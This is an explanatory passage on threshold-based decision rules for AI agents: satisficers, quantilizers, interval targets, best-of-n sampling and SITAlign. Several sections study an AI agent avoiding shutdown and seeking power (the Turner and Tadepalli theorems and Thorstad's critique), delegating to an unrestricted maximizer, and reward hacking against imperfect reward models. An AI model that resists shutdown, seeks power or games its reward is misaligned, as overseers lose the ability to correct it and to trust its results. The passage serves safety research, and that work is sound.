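An agent that can't change its own code could still build a separate maximizer. Another commenter considered this the more realistic danger, because the new agent might keep gathering resources after its maker was satisfied. But a satisficer might make only modest demands, since trying to take over could provoke opposition that defeats it.

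If the level applies to expected value, an agent may also accept gambles that almost certainly produce nothing. For example, a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected value of 10, which exceeds a level of 9. More capable agents may find more gambles like this. Simon's stricter test rejects them because it requires every possible outcome to be satisfactory.

Requiring the expected utility to stay above the level forever doesn't help either. Armstrong observes that the agent could blind itself or switch itself off once it reached the level, because its estimate can't fall if it receives no new information.

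#### Why a quantilizer may not delegate

The objection applies at least as strongly to the margin and fraction rules as to a fixed level. Handing over to a perfect maximizer yields U*, which always meets either threshold if U* is positive and the handover loses no utility. MIRI defends Taylor's quantilizer by replying that maximizing can be a good way to satisfice without being a good way to quantilize. A satisficer may reach its threshold by any means, but a quantilizer must choose each action with a probability of at most 1/q times its weight in the reference distribution, however high a maximizer would score.

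This depends on delegation being rare in the reference distribution. That could be a poor assumption if the distribution reflects recent behaviour, since many people now hand tasks to AI agents. They may rarely hand one to an unrestricted maximizer, but a designer would have to make sure that the distribution distinguishes unrestricted maximizers from other AI agents.

### Does a threshold stop an agent from seeking power?

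Another argument, unlike the delegation objection, applies even if the agent remains a satisficer. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that in certain environments, optimal agents avoid shutdown and keep their options open under most reward functions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the result to many agents that aren't optimal, including satisficers.

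They begin with the video game Pac-Man. The player can go left and be killed at once by a ghost, or go right and get a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. A maximizer takes the best outcome, and a satisficer with a threshold of 3 picks at random among the outcomes with a utility of at least 3.

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Maximizer's chance of survival | Satisficer's chance of survival |
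|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 100% | 50% |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 100% | 100% |

The maximizer survives in four of the six cases. The satisficer is certain to survive in two and has a 50% chance of surviving in each of the other four. Averaged over the six cases, both agents survive two thirds of the time.

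#### What "retargetable" means

A decision rule is retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another set, B, if some way of rearranging the utilities among the outcomes turns every case in which the agent favours A into one in which it favours B. An agent that picks the ghost whatever the utilities isn't retargetable.

Suppose an agent can switch itself off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which leaves three others within reach. The four outcomes have different utilities, and exactly one utility meets the agent's threshold. These utilities can be assigned to the outcomes in 24 ways.

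1. Take the assignments in which switching off clears the level. There are six of them, because the other three utilities can go in any order.
2. In one of these, swap the utility of switching off with that of another outcome. The agent now has to stay on to reach its level.
3. Do the same with each of the other two outcomes, and then repeat this for all six assignments. This gives 6 × 3 = 18 assignments, no two of them alike.

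The agent therefore stays on in 18 of the 24 assignments. In general, if B contains n copies of A, at least n times as many assignments favour B as favour A. A "copy" is a set of outcomes that becomes identical to A after relabelling. Assignments that favour neither set don't count.

A lower level doesn't change the average. If two of the four outcomes clear it, the agent is certain to stay on in 12 assignments and has an even chance of staying on in the other 12, so it still stays on 75% of the time on average. Any rule that depends only on the utilities and always picks an outcome gives each outcome an average chance of one in four over the 24 assignments.

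Turner and Tadepalli's results cover many kinds of agents, including maximizers, minimizers, satisficers that pick at random, agents that take the best of k random draws, and quantilizers with equal weights. A more general theorem covers any rule whose choice probabilities depend only on the expected utilities of the available options. It therefore also applies to an agent that picks at random from the options that a margin, fraction or range rule accepts.

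#### What breaks the symmetry

The result no longer follows if the agent treats outcomes differently for reasons other than their utility. Suppose a quantilizer's reference distribution gives switching off a weight of 97% and each of the three other outcomes 1%. With q = 0.5, the agent switches off at least 94% of the time in all 24 assignments, because even when switching off has the lowest utility, the three better outcomes fill only 3 of the top 50 percentage points. With q = 0.01, however, any single outcome fills the top share, so the agent again stays on in 18 of the 24 assignments. A small q can undo the protection that human-based weights provide.

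The order of search can also break the symmetry. Suppose a satisficer always considers switching off first, and switches off if that outcome clears the level. If three of the four outcomes clear the level, the agent switches off in 18 of the 24 assignments. If only one does, it switches off in six. So an easy level can reverse the tendency if the agent considers a harmless option first, but not if it chooses at random from the same acceptable set.

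#### Why capability matters

An agent can't be retargeted to an outcome it doesn't know how to reach. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores a temple. Far more final screens are possible if the player leaves the first room, so an agent that chooses among final screens by reward will leave the room under most reward functions. But DQN, an early deep learning algorithm, never learned to leave that room, and no change in its rewards for collecting items could make it leave.

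If an algorithm can explore three more rooms, swapping the key's reward with the sword's is enough to make it fetch the sword. One that can explore the whole level, as Go-Explore probably can, has many more possible targets. Turner and Tadepalli therefore expect retargetability to increase as training methods improve.

This also explains why random behaviour usually looks harmless. Someone who turns a steering wheel at random doesn't get far. But a satisficer that picks at random from the outcomes it can reliably bring about is like someone who drives to a random destination and may end up anywhere on the map.

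Turner and Tadepalli don't claim to have proved that people will build power-seeking AI. Their result isn't a concern if the agent's goals match ours or if its decisions aren't retargetable. They consider it less worrying if only individual actions, not final outcomes, are retargetable. They also don't yet see how to apply it to some of the more realistic models, in which the agent observes only part of a world with infinitely many states.

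### How much the counting proves

The philosopher David Thorstad has criticized results of this kind in two papers. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) examines the 2021 theorem about optimal agents and an earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, in which an agent moves resources between regions of the universe. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) focuses on the 2021 theorem. Most of Thorstad's objections to that theorem also apply to Turner and Tadepalli's extension.

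Thorstad criticizes an argument from instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would find the same intermediate goals useful. He grants that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. To show that AI threatens humanity, one would have to show that many agents would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering us.

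The theorems establish something weaker, because "power" in them means being well placed to achieve one's goals, which is compatible with wanting to help people or save the whales. The theorems are also based on counts of outcomes, without any measure of how much power each outcome requires. Thorstad cites an argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options, because the agent would have fewer others to interact with.

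#### Whose utilities could have been different?

It also isn't obvious what "most" assignments of utility have to do with a particular agent. An agent acts on the utilities it has, not on rearrangements of them. Thorstad therefore thinks the claim makes sense only as a claim about design, that the agent could easily have ended up with one of the other assignments. Whether it could have depends on how people train agents, which the theorems don't model.

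Thorstad compares this with choosing whether to help an old lady across the street or rob her, which he values at 1 and −100. He would rob her if the values were swapped. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would increase the number of rearrangements of the values that favour a crime, but neither fact makes him likely to commit one.

Thorstad gives some evidence that AI systems have relevant moral understanding. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everybody tumours to speed up the research, it said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. This is better evidence of what the model understands than of what it would do. Thorstad accepts that an agent might understand morality without acting on it, but he thinks someone has to argue for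 such a failure instead of assuming it.

Turner and Tadepalli speculate about the missing step, suggesting that different reward settings would train different internal goals into an agent, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. Thorstad replies that this suggestion goes well beyond the formal results and needs its own argument.

#### Dreamland

One of Thorstad's objections concerns how the theorems count outcomes. Suppose we replace the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move between any two states but can never leave, and it only does things like counting sheep. If the network is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland.

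In the four-outcome case, splitting the "off" outcome into nine harmless versions gives twelve outcomes. If exactly one outcome clears the level, it is harmless in 75% of assignments, up from 25% before the split.

Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If the trick works, the danger has an easy solution. If it fails because a sophisticated agent would see that all the harmless states are much alike, then counting states was never a good guide to what the agent would do. Copies of an option cause the same difficulty for the top-share rule when options are weighted equally.

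#### What survives

The theorems are still valid despite these objections. But 18 assignments out of 24 amount to a 75% probability only if all the assignments are equally likely, and designers don't assign utilities at random. So we can't use the theorems to work out how likely a satisficer is to resist shutdown.

The theorems are still useful for comparing rules. Replacing a maximizer with a satisficer that picks at random, or with an equal-weight quantilizer, doesn't address the worry that most goals would lead the agent to seek power. If good training makes harmful goals unlikely, that is reassuring about a maximizer too. A satisficer may still be safer in other ways, for instance because it doesn't exploit every small error in its utility function. But to weaken the tendency that the theorems describe, a designer has to favour harmless options directly, through the reference distribution,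 the order of search or some other means.

### A target with an upper end

In the discussion of Armstrong's post, one commenter proposed an agent that scores 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. It would have no incentive to become a paperclip maximizer, because a maximizer would overshoot that range. Armstrong replied that the agent was already a maximizer, but with a bounded utility function.

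In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) describe an agent that aims for such an interval without treating it as a score to maximize. Their algorithm guarantees that the agent's expected total over a whole task falls within the interval. It requires a model of the environment with a finite number of states, known probabilities and no way to return to an earlier state.

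Suppose the target is 60 to 70, and the agent has three possible first actions. Each action allows a range of expected totals, depending on what the agent does afterwards.

| Action | Lowest expected total | Highest expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 20 | 50 |
| Steady | 45 | 85 |
| Bold | 80 | 100 |

The agent works out these ranges backwards from the end of the task and then chooses an action as follows:

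1. It picks a candidate action by any method it likes.
2. If the target fits inside that action's range, it takes the action. Steady passes this test.
3. If not, it shifts the target just far enough to fit. For Cautious, the target becomes 40 to 50.
4. It then picks a second action on the other side to compensate. For Bold, the shifted target is 80 to 90.
5. It chooses between the two at random, with probabilities that bring the average back to the original target. Here each action gets 50%, since halfway between 40–50 and 80–90 is 60–70.

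The agent makes its own candidate as likely as it can. Narrowing the targets gives it more freedom to do this. If it aims for exactly 50 after Cautious and exactly 80 after Bold, it can choose Cautious two thirds of the time and still expect 60. But narrower targets leave it less freedom at later steps, so the designer has to decide how quickly they may narrow.

#### Passing the target on

After each action, the agent sees which state it has reached and sets a new target for the rest of the task. Suppose it chose Steady, which leads with equal probability to an unlucky state, where the remaining range is 25 to 65, or a lucky state, where the remaining range is 65 to 105.

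The middle of the old target, 65, was halfway up Steady's range of 45 to 85. The agent therefore centres the new target halfway up the new range and keeps the same width if it can. The new target is 40 to 50 in the unlucky state and 80 to 90 in the lucky one, which again averages 60 to 70. Lowering the target after bad luck means the agent doesn't have to aim close to the maximum of 65, as it would if it kept the target of 60 to 70.

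If the new range is too narrow for the whole target, the agent shrinks the target until it fits. The new targets are then all attainable, and their average stays inside the old one, so the guarantee holds to the end. If the task awards points along the way, the agent subtracts the points already earned from its target.

#### What the agent must know

The simplest version needs the lowest and highest expected totals for every state and action, which is even more information than the range rule needs. But Dima and colleagues show that the algorithm doesn't need the exact extremes. With a single measure, two known policies are generally enough if the target overlaps the interval between their expected totals. An agent that knows one policy worth 50 and another worth 90 can aim for 60 to 70 without knowing U*. It couldn't use those two policies to aim for 95 to 98, even if some other policy could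 reach that range.

The preparation takes time proportional to the number of possible transitions from one state to another through some action. Each later decision takes time proportional to the number of actions, however many states there are. For environments too complex to analyse fully, the agent could learn approximate ranges by reinforcement learning.

#### How this differs from satisficing and quantilizing

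A satisficer's target is also an interval, with U* as its upper end. The algorithm can start with such a target and still behave differently from a satisficer later. Suppose an agent wants at least 60 and takes an action with a range of 40 to 80, so its target is 60 to 80. Two equally likely states follow, with ranges of 40 to 60 and 40 to 100. The middle of the target is three quarters of the way up the old range, so in the second state the agent centers its new target at 85 and aims for 75 to 95. An ordinary satisficer would also accept 100, but this agent now has an upper limit of 95.

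Dima and colleagues explain that quantilizing isn't a special case of their algorithm, because a quantilizer gives some probability to every result above its cutoff. With a single measure, they can reproduce this behaviour by moving both ends of the target in proportion to the range. In the example, the target of 60 to 80 would become 70 to 100 in the second state, so the maximum would remain acceptable. Their algorithm needs no reference distribution, but without one it can't limit hidden costs as a quantilizer does.

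An upper end also helps with the delegation objection. Handing the task to a maximizer of U would usually overshoot the target, so the agent couldn't simply count that as an acceptable plan. But an upper end alone doesn't avoid the retargetability result. If exactly one of four outcomes falls inside the interval and the agent can choose only by expected utility, reaching that outcome still requires staying on in 18 of 24 assignments.

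#### An average can hide extremes

A target of 60 to 70 stays the same if U* rises from 100 to 10,000, but it applies only to the expected total. Suppose the agent's preferred action is worth 0 and the only action above the target is worth 10,000. The agent can meet the target by taking the extreme action 0.6% of the time and its preferred action otherwise, for an expected total of 60. Every actual result is then either 0 or 10,000, far from the target, and the extreme action may be what the upper end was meant to prevent.

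Because the candidate action can be chosen freely, the designer may be able to reduce this risk. Dima and colleagues suggest favouring actions that keep the total from varying much, stay close to a default policy learned from people, or avoid states from which the agent could make the world very unpredictable. They advise choosing at random with a bias towards the safer actions, rather than maximizing any of these safety measures, because maximizing them could cause the same problems as maximizing the original score.

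The target can also cover several measures at once. A shopping agent might have to buy exactly ten apples and oranges in total, at an average price of no more than one euro each. A delivery robot might need at least a 95% chance of delivering a parcel and at most a 1% chance of breaking it. The robot can't make up for breaking parcels by delivering more, as it could if a single score combined the two. But such requirements protect only against harms somebody has thought to measure, whereas the quantilizer's limit also covers harms nobody has identified.

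## Applying thresholds to sampled answers and trained agents

A language model can give many answers to the same prompt, so a developer can draw several and keep a good one. The developer usually compares them with a reward model, a second model that scores each answer. Reward models typically learn from people's judgements of which of two answers is better, so the score is only an estimate of what people want. The menu is every answer the language model could give, and the natural reference distribution is how often it gives each one.

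The most common method is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and returns the one with the highest score. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the method needs no extra training and works with almost any model, but it can make results worse if the reward model is flawed.

### Best-of-n and the top-share rule

Best-of-n has no cutoff. With n = 10, the chosen answer is in the model's top 10% about 65% of the time, while a quantilizer with q = 0.1 always picks from the top 10%.

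Let u be the share of the model's answers that score lower than a given answer. That answer can win in any of the n draws, but only if the other n − 1 all score lower. Best-of-n therefore multiplies its probability by

n × u^(n−1).

For n = 10, this factor is almost 10 at the top, 3.9 at the 90th percentile and 0.02 at the median. The quantilizer multiplies the probability of every answer in the top 10% by 10 and never gives any other answer. Neither method raises the probability of any answer more than tenfold, but the quantilizer's distribution differs more from the base model's overall.

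Researchers measure this distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer, divide its probability after selection by its probability under the base model and take the natural logarithm. The divergence is the average of these logarithms over the answers given after selection, in units called nats. For the quantilizer the ratio is always 10, so the divergence is ln 10, or 2.30 nats. For best-of-n, *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives an upper bound of

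ln n − (n − 1)/n,

which is 1.40 nats for n = 10.

| Method | Average percentile of the choice | Largest rise in any answer's probability | Divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 95 | 10 times | 2.30 |
| Best of 10 | 91 | 10 times | 1.40 |
| Best of 19 | 95 | 19 times | 2.00 |
| Best of 26 | 96 | 26 times | 2.30 |

These figures assume that no single answer is common. If the model gives one answer 20% of the time, best-of-10 gives it at most 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89% of the time, which is only 4.5 times as often. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) uses this limit to bound the divergence more generally.

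For rare, very harmful answers, the largest rise in any answer's probability is a better measure of risk than the divergence. Best-of-26 has the same divergence as the quantilizer, but it can make a harmful answer up to 26 times as likely, compared with at most 10 times for the quantilizer.

### When a higher score stops meaning a better answer

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2023 finding by Gao, Schulman and Hilton that optimizing against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower quality as measured by a stronger one. Researchers call this over-optimization or reward hacking.

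Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, studied reward hacking in best-of-n sampling. They treated an established reward model's scores as true quality and trained much smaller reward models to imitate its preferences, in some runs with a quarter of the training labels wrong. The small models then ranked 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, true quality rose with n at first and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising.

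Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, found the same pattern on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, where the accuracy of several language models improved with n and later declined. They also designed a more pessimistic method, which limits how strongly selection can favour answers that the base model rarely gives. They proved that this method's performance doesn't degrade as n grows.

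A simpler remedy is soft best-of-n, which picks among the n answers at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(λ × score). With λ = 0 all n are equally likely, and with a very large λ it becomes ordinary best-of-n. Khalaf and colleagues tried it on 60,000 answers to one prompt, after reversing the relation between score and quality for the top 5%. Once n reached about 50, the best λ gave roughly 10% more true reward than best-of-n. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) likewise concludes that an intermediate λ is best when the score is imperfect. Finding the best λ requires true quality ratings for at least a sample of answers.

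#### What happens at the top of the ranking

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, explain the decline through the ranking. If Q(u) is the average true quality of answers at rank u, then the expected true quality of best-of-n is

∫ Q(u) × n × u^(n−1) du, for u from 0 to 1.

As n grows, best-of-n puts more weight on the answers that the reward model ranks highest. At n = 64, about half of the weight is above the 99th percentile, so best-of-n can choose badly even if the reward model ranks 99% of answers correctly. The quality of the chosen answer can decline as n grows only if Q falls at some point as rank improves.

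Gui and colleagues prove that true quality can't change direction more often as n grows than it does along the ranking. Khalaf and colleagues state that it can change direction at most once as n grows, for any bounded measure of quality, but this is too strong. Suppose true quality is 0 in the bottom half of the ranking, 1 from there to the 99th percentile, 0 up to the 99.99th, and 1 above that. Best-of-n then has an average quality of 0.49 at n = 1, 0.90 at n = 10, 0.10 at n = 1,000 and almost 1 at n = 100,000. Stopping at the first decline is therefore safe only if true quality has a single peak.

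At very large n, the quality of the chosen answer depends on how the errors in the score are distributed. If they follow a normal distribution and are equally large for good and bad answers, quality never declines. In a simulation in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), it kept rising up to n = 65,536. If the errors follow a Laplace distribution, in which large errors are more common, quality levels off above that of the average answer. If very large errors are more common still, as under a power law, the highest score eventually reflects a huge error, and the chosen answer is no better on average than a random one. If errors are largest for the worst answers, the chosen answer can be worse than a random one even when the errors are normally distributed.

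#### How often it happens

Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, using a public data set from 2024 with 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top eighth of answers was at least as good as the average answer. The other six were all on a Python programming task, and in four of them the top eighth was clearly worse than average.

| Reward model | Best n | Accuracy lost by n = 32 |
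|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 1 | 7.6 points |
| Starling-7B | 1 | 16.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 1 | 17.1 points |

For the last three, any selection did harm. Gui and colleagues then chose a limit on n using half of the prompts and tested it on the other half. In the six bad combinations, the limit raised accuracy by 9.2 points on average compared with n = 32. A more common measure, how often the reward model ranks a correct answer above a wrong one, predicted the failures about as well as their own measure of the top eighth.

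Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, give more reason for concern. They scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. With few draws the higher average matters most, and with many draws the wider spread does. If both groups have normally distributed scores, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

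n* = exp(gap² / (2 × difference²)),

where "gap" is the difference between the average scores and "difference" is the difference between the standard deviations. Suppose correct answers average 1 point more and have a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.3, n* is about 260. If it is 1.5, n* is about 7.

Yano and colleagues turn this into a stopping rule that can be used without knowing which answers are correct. The rule fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores, treats the one with the higher average as the scores of correct answers, and stops once n passes the estimated n*, but never before 32 draws. For a reward model with frequent over-optimization, the rule improved accuracy on the affected data sets and used fewer draws. It can't help when wrong answers have the higher average score, because it then treats them as correct.

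The two results are compatible. With 32 answers per prompt, Gui and colleagues could not have seen a decline that begins at n = 260.

### Stopping at a level instead of drawing n answers

Best-of-n keeps drawing even if the first answer is excellent. A fixed threshold would let the model stop early, and it can be set by weighing the expected improvement from another draw against a penalty for drawing. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, apply a classical result from economics. If the distribution of scores is known and each draw carries a penalty of c points, the best threshold L is the score that a new draw would improve on by c points on average, counting lower scores as zero improvement. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the average improvement is (100 − L)²/200. With a penalty of 0.5 points per draw, L is 90, and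 the model needs ten draws on average. With a penalty of 2 points, L falls to 80 and the average to five draws.

A single score threshold doesn't suit every prompt, however, because typical scores differ greatly between prompts. Kalayci and colleagues therefore estimate the 99th percentile of each prompt's scores and judge answers by how close they come to it. Their method matched the reward of best-of-n with 15–35% fewer answers.

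*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) replaces each score with its estimated percentile for that prompt. The method draws one batch of answers, then decides whether a second would be worth the time and computation. If the best answer is at the 60th percentile, ten more draws will raise the best percentile by 31 points on average. If it is at the 90th, the average gain is only 3.8 points. The stopping threshold is lower when the first batch is slow, because the second will probably be slow too. In simulations, the method reached the same reward as best-of-n with a lower combined penalty for answers drawn and waiting time.

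Percentiles solve the problem of scale, but a high rank doesn't guarantee a good answer. Jacobson and colleagues note that for mathematics or code, where a score may directly measure correctness, using the score itself optimizes average accuracy, while using percentiles does not.

### SITAlign

In *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025), Chehade, Ghosal and colleagues present SITAlign, a method that maximizes one score, such as helpfulness, and requires others, such as harmlessness, only to reach a fixed level.

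An experiment tested whether a threshold for harmlessness made sense. The language model Zephyr-7B-β wrote 20 answers to each test prompt, a reward model scored them from −36 to 0, and GPT-4 judged whether they were harmless. More than 90% of answers scoring at least −12 were harmless, so −12 was chosen as the threshold. Almost one in ten answers that meet it could still be harmful, which may be too many for dangerous subjects.

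SITAlign writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It samples a continuation for each of ten candidate tokens to estimate the final scores, then picks one of the tokens at random, favouring those with better estimates. Each required level has a multiplier, which is zero if the answer is already expected to reach that level. Otherwise, the multiplier makes tokens that help to reach the level more likely to be picked.

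| Language model | Prompts | Score to maximize | Score with a required level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
| MPT-7B-Chat | Anthropic-HH | Helpfulness | Humour |
| Minotaur-7B | Summarize-from-Feedback | Summary quality | Faithfulness |

In these tests, the required level was the score at which GPT-4 rated an answer at least as good as the baseline model's half the time. This score was −12 for harmlessness and −0.5 for humour. On the first task, SITAlign beat a leading method, which maximizes a weighted sum of the scores, by 22.3% in how often GPT-4 rated its answers at least as helpful as the baseline's. The weighted-sum method did better on harmlessness, as expected, because SITAlign trades harmlessness above the required level for helpfulness. GPT-4 helped set the required level and also judged the results, so any flaw in its judgment affects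 both.

The level applies to the expected score, so if every answer must be acceptable, the developer also has to check the finished answer.

#### The bound on lost quality

Chehade and colleagues limit the loss in a combined quantity, the main score plus each other score's surplus over its level multiplied by its price, minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. If the prices are exactly right, the loss is at most

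α × D,

where D is the divergence of the ideal policy from the reference model and α is a setting of the method. With α = 1, as in the experiments, and a divergence of 2 nats, the loss is at most 2 points. Since SITAlign only approximates the prices, there is an additional loss of at most

Λ × (β₁ × K + β_max),

where Λ is the largest size of the set of prices, β₁ is the weight on staying close to the base model, K measures how sharply the calculation reacts to a change in prices, and β_max is the highest required level. If no level affects the choice, the prices are zero and this part disappears.

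A surplus on one score can offset a shortfall on another in the combined quantity, so the loss can be small even when some level wasn't met. The bounds also cover only the scores, so if the helpfulness score is wrong, they don't limit the loss of true helpfulness. Chehade and colleagues leave open whether their method reduces over-optimization.

### Agents trained on a top share or a target

Before these experiments with language models, researchers tested thresholds on agents in games. Carey's quantilizers, described earlier, learned by imitating the highest-scoring fraction of recorded games. In the car task, the agent got points for moving to the right, so an optimizer parked on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish. In pinball, the optimizer trapped the ball between two bumpers and could score forever.

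Carey trained quantilizers with q = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, five times for each value. In the car and robot tasks, a smaller q raised the score the agent was given, as expected. In pinball there was no clear trend, so imitating better games didn't reliably produce better play. A small q also left very few games to imitate. Language models largely remove this shortage because they can produce thousands of answers to one prompt, as in the experiments by Khalaf and colleagues.

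Researchers have also tried to train agents to reach a target on average instead of maximizing. In 2023 experiments, they adapted Q-learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to estimate the total reward that will follow each action. In the first version, the agent aimed at each step for a value a fixed proportion λ of the way from its lowest estimate to its highest. Averaged over ten training runs with 100 test episodes each, the total reward rose in proportion to λ in a repeated bandit problem but not in other environments. In one simple example, the agent's average total was 20 × λ², so λ = 0.5 yielded a quarter of the maximum instead of half.

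A second version set a target for total reward and updated it after each step. The results were promising in the bandit problem but poor in some small grid worlds, mostly because the agents' estimates were inaccurate. Suppose three actions are worth 40, 70 and 100, but the agent estimates 20, 35 and 50. A maximizer still chooses correctly, because the order is right. An agent aiming for 70 estimates that every action falls short, so it takes the one with the highest estimate and gets 100. The trained agents made this kind of mistake early on. Updating the target by subtracting the rewards already received worked better than rescaling it to fit the estimates, although rescaling caught up in two environments when training was extended from 100,000 steps to a million.

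The 2024 algorithm by Dima and colleagues avoids this difficulty by calculating from a known model of the environment. They compare it with decision transformers, which also aim for a particular expected total but can handle only one measure.

### Do models stop at a stated target?

An agent instructed to reach a target may keep improving its score after reaching it. In coding agents, this extra work can do harm. *SpecBench* (2026) reports that the gap between measured and real performance widens as agents get more steps.

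*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) tested a related tendency, persisting with a goal after a better one becomes available. People persist for a long time, and Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro persisted about as much. Other models' persistence ranged from very low to very high. But an agent can change goals quickly and still overshoot each one, so this doesn't settle whether models stop at a target.

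To test this directly, an experimenter could ask a coding agent to reduce a program's running time to two seconds and give it far more steps than it needs. The experimenter would count the changes the agent made after the program reached two seconds and use hidden tests to check whether any of them broke something. Telling other copies of the agent to make the program "as fast as possible" would show whether the target made any difference.

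### Checks before reusing a threshold

A threshold chosen for one model may not suit its successor. Suppose 80% of an old model's answers are harmless and 90% of those pass the threshold, while 20% are harmful and a fifth of those pass. About 95% of the accepted answers are then harmless. If a new model writes just as many harmful answers, but so smoothly that half of them pass, that share falls to 88%. People can estimate this share by judging a fresh sample of accepted answers. With 100 answers, the estimate is accurate to within about six percentage points. The sample should come from the answers that the whole system returns, because selecting for helpfulness can change which answers pass the harmlessness test.

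The score's ranking of the best answers is also worth checking. For best-of-n, the developer can compare the true quality of roughly the top 1/n of answers with that of the answers just below them. This needs at least n answers per prompt, and preferably several times as many, so a test with 32 answers per prompt is not evidence that n = 1,000 is safe. If true quality falls near the top of the ranking, a smaller n is safer.

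The limit on how much selection can raise an answer's probability is relative to the current base model. If an update raises a harmful answer's probability from one in a million to one in 10,000, best-of-10 may give that answer once in 1,000 attempts instead of once in 100,000, although n hasn't changed. Developers can also cause such a shift by training a new model on the answers that best-of-10 selected from the old one. If the new model imitates them perfectly, applying best-of-10 again with the same scores is equivalent to applying best-of-100 to the original model, and a rare answer can become 100 times as likely as it was originally.
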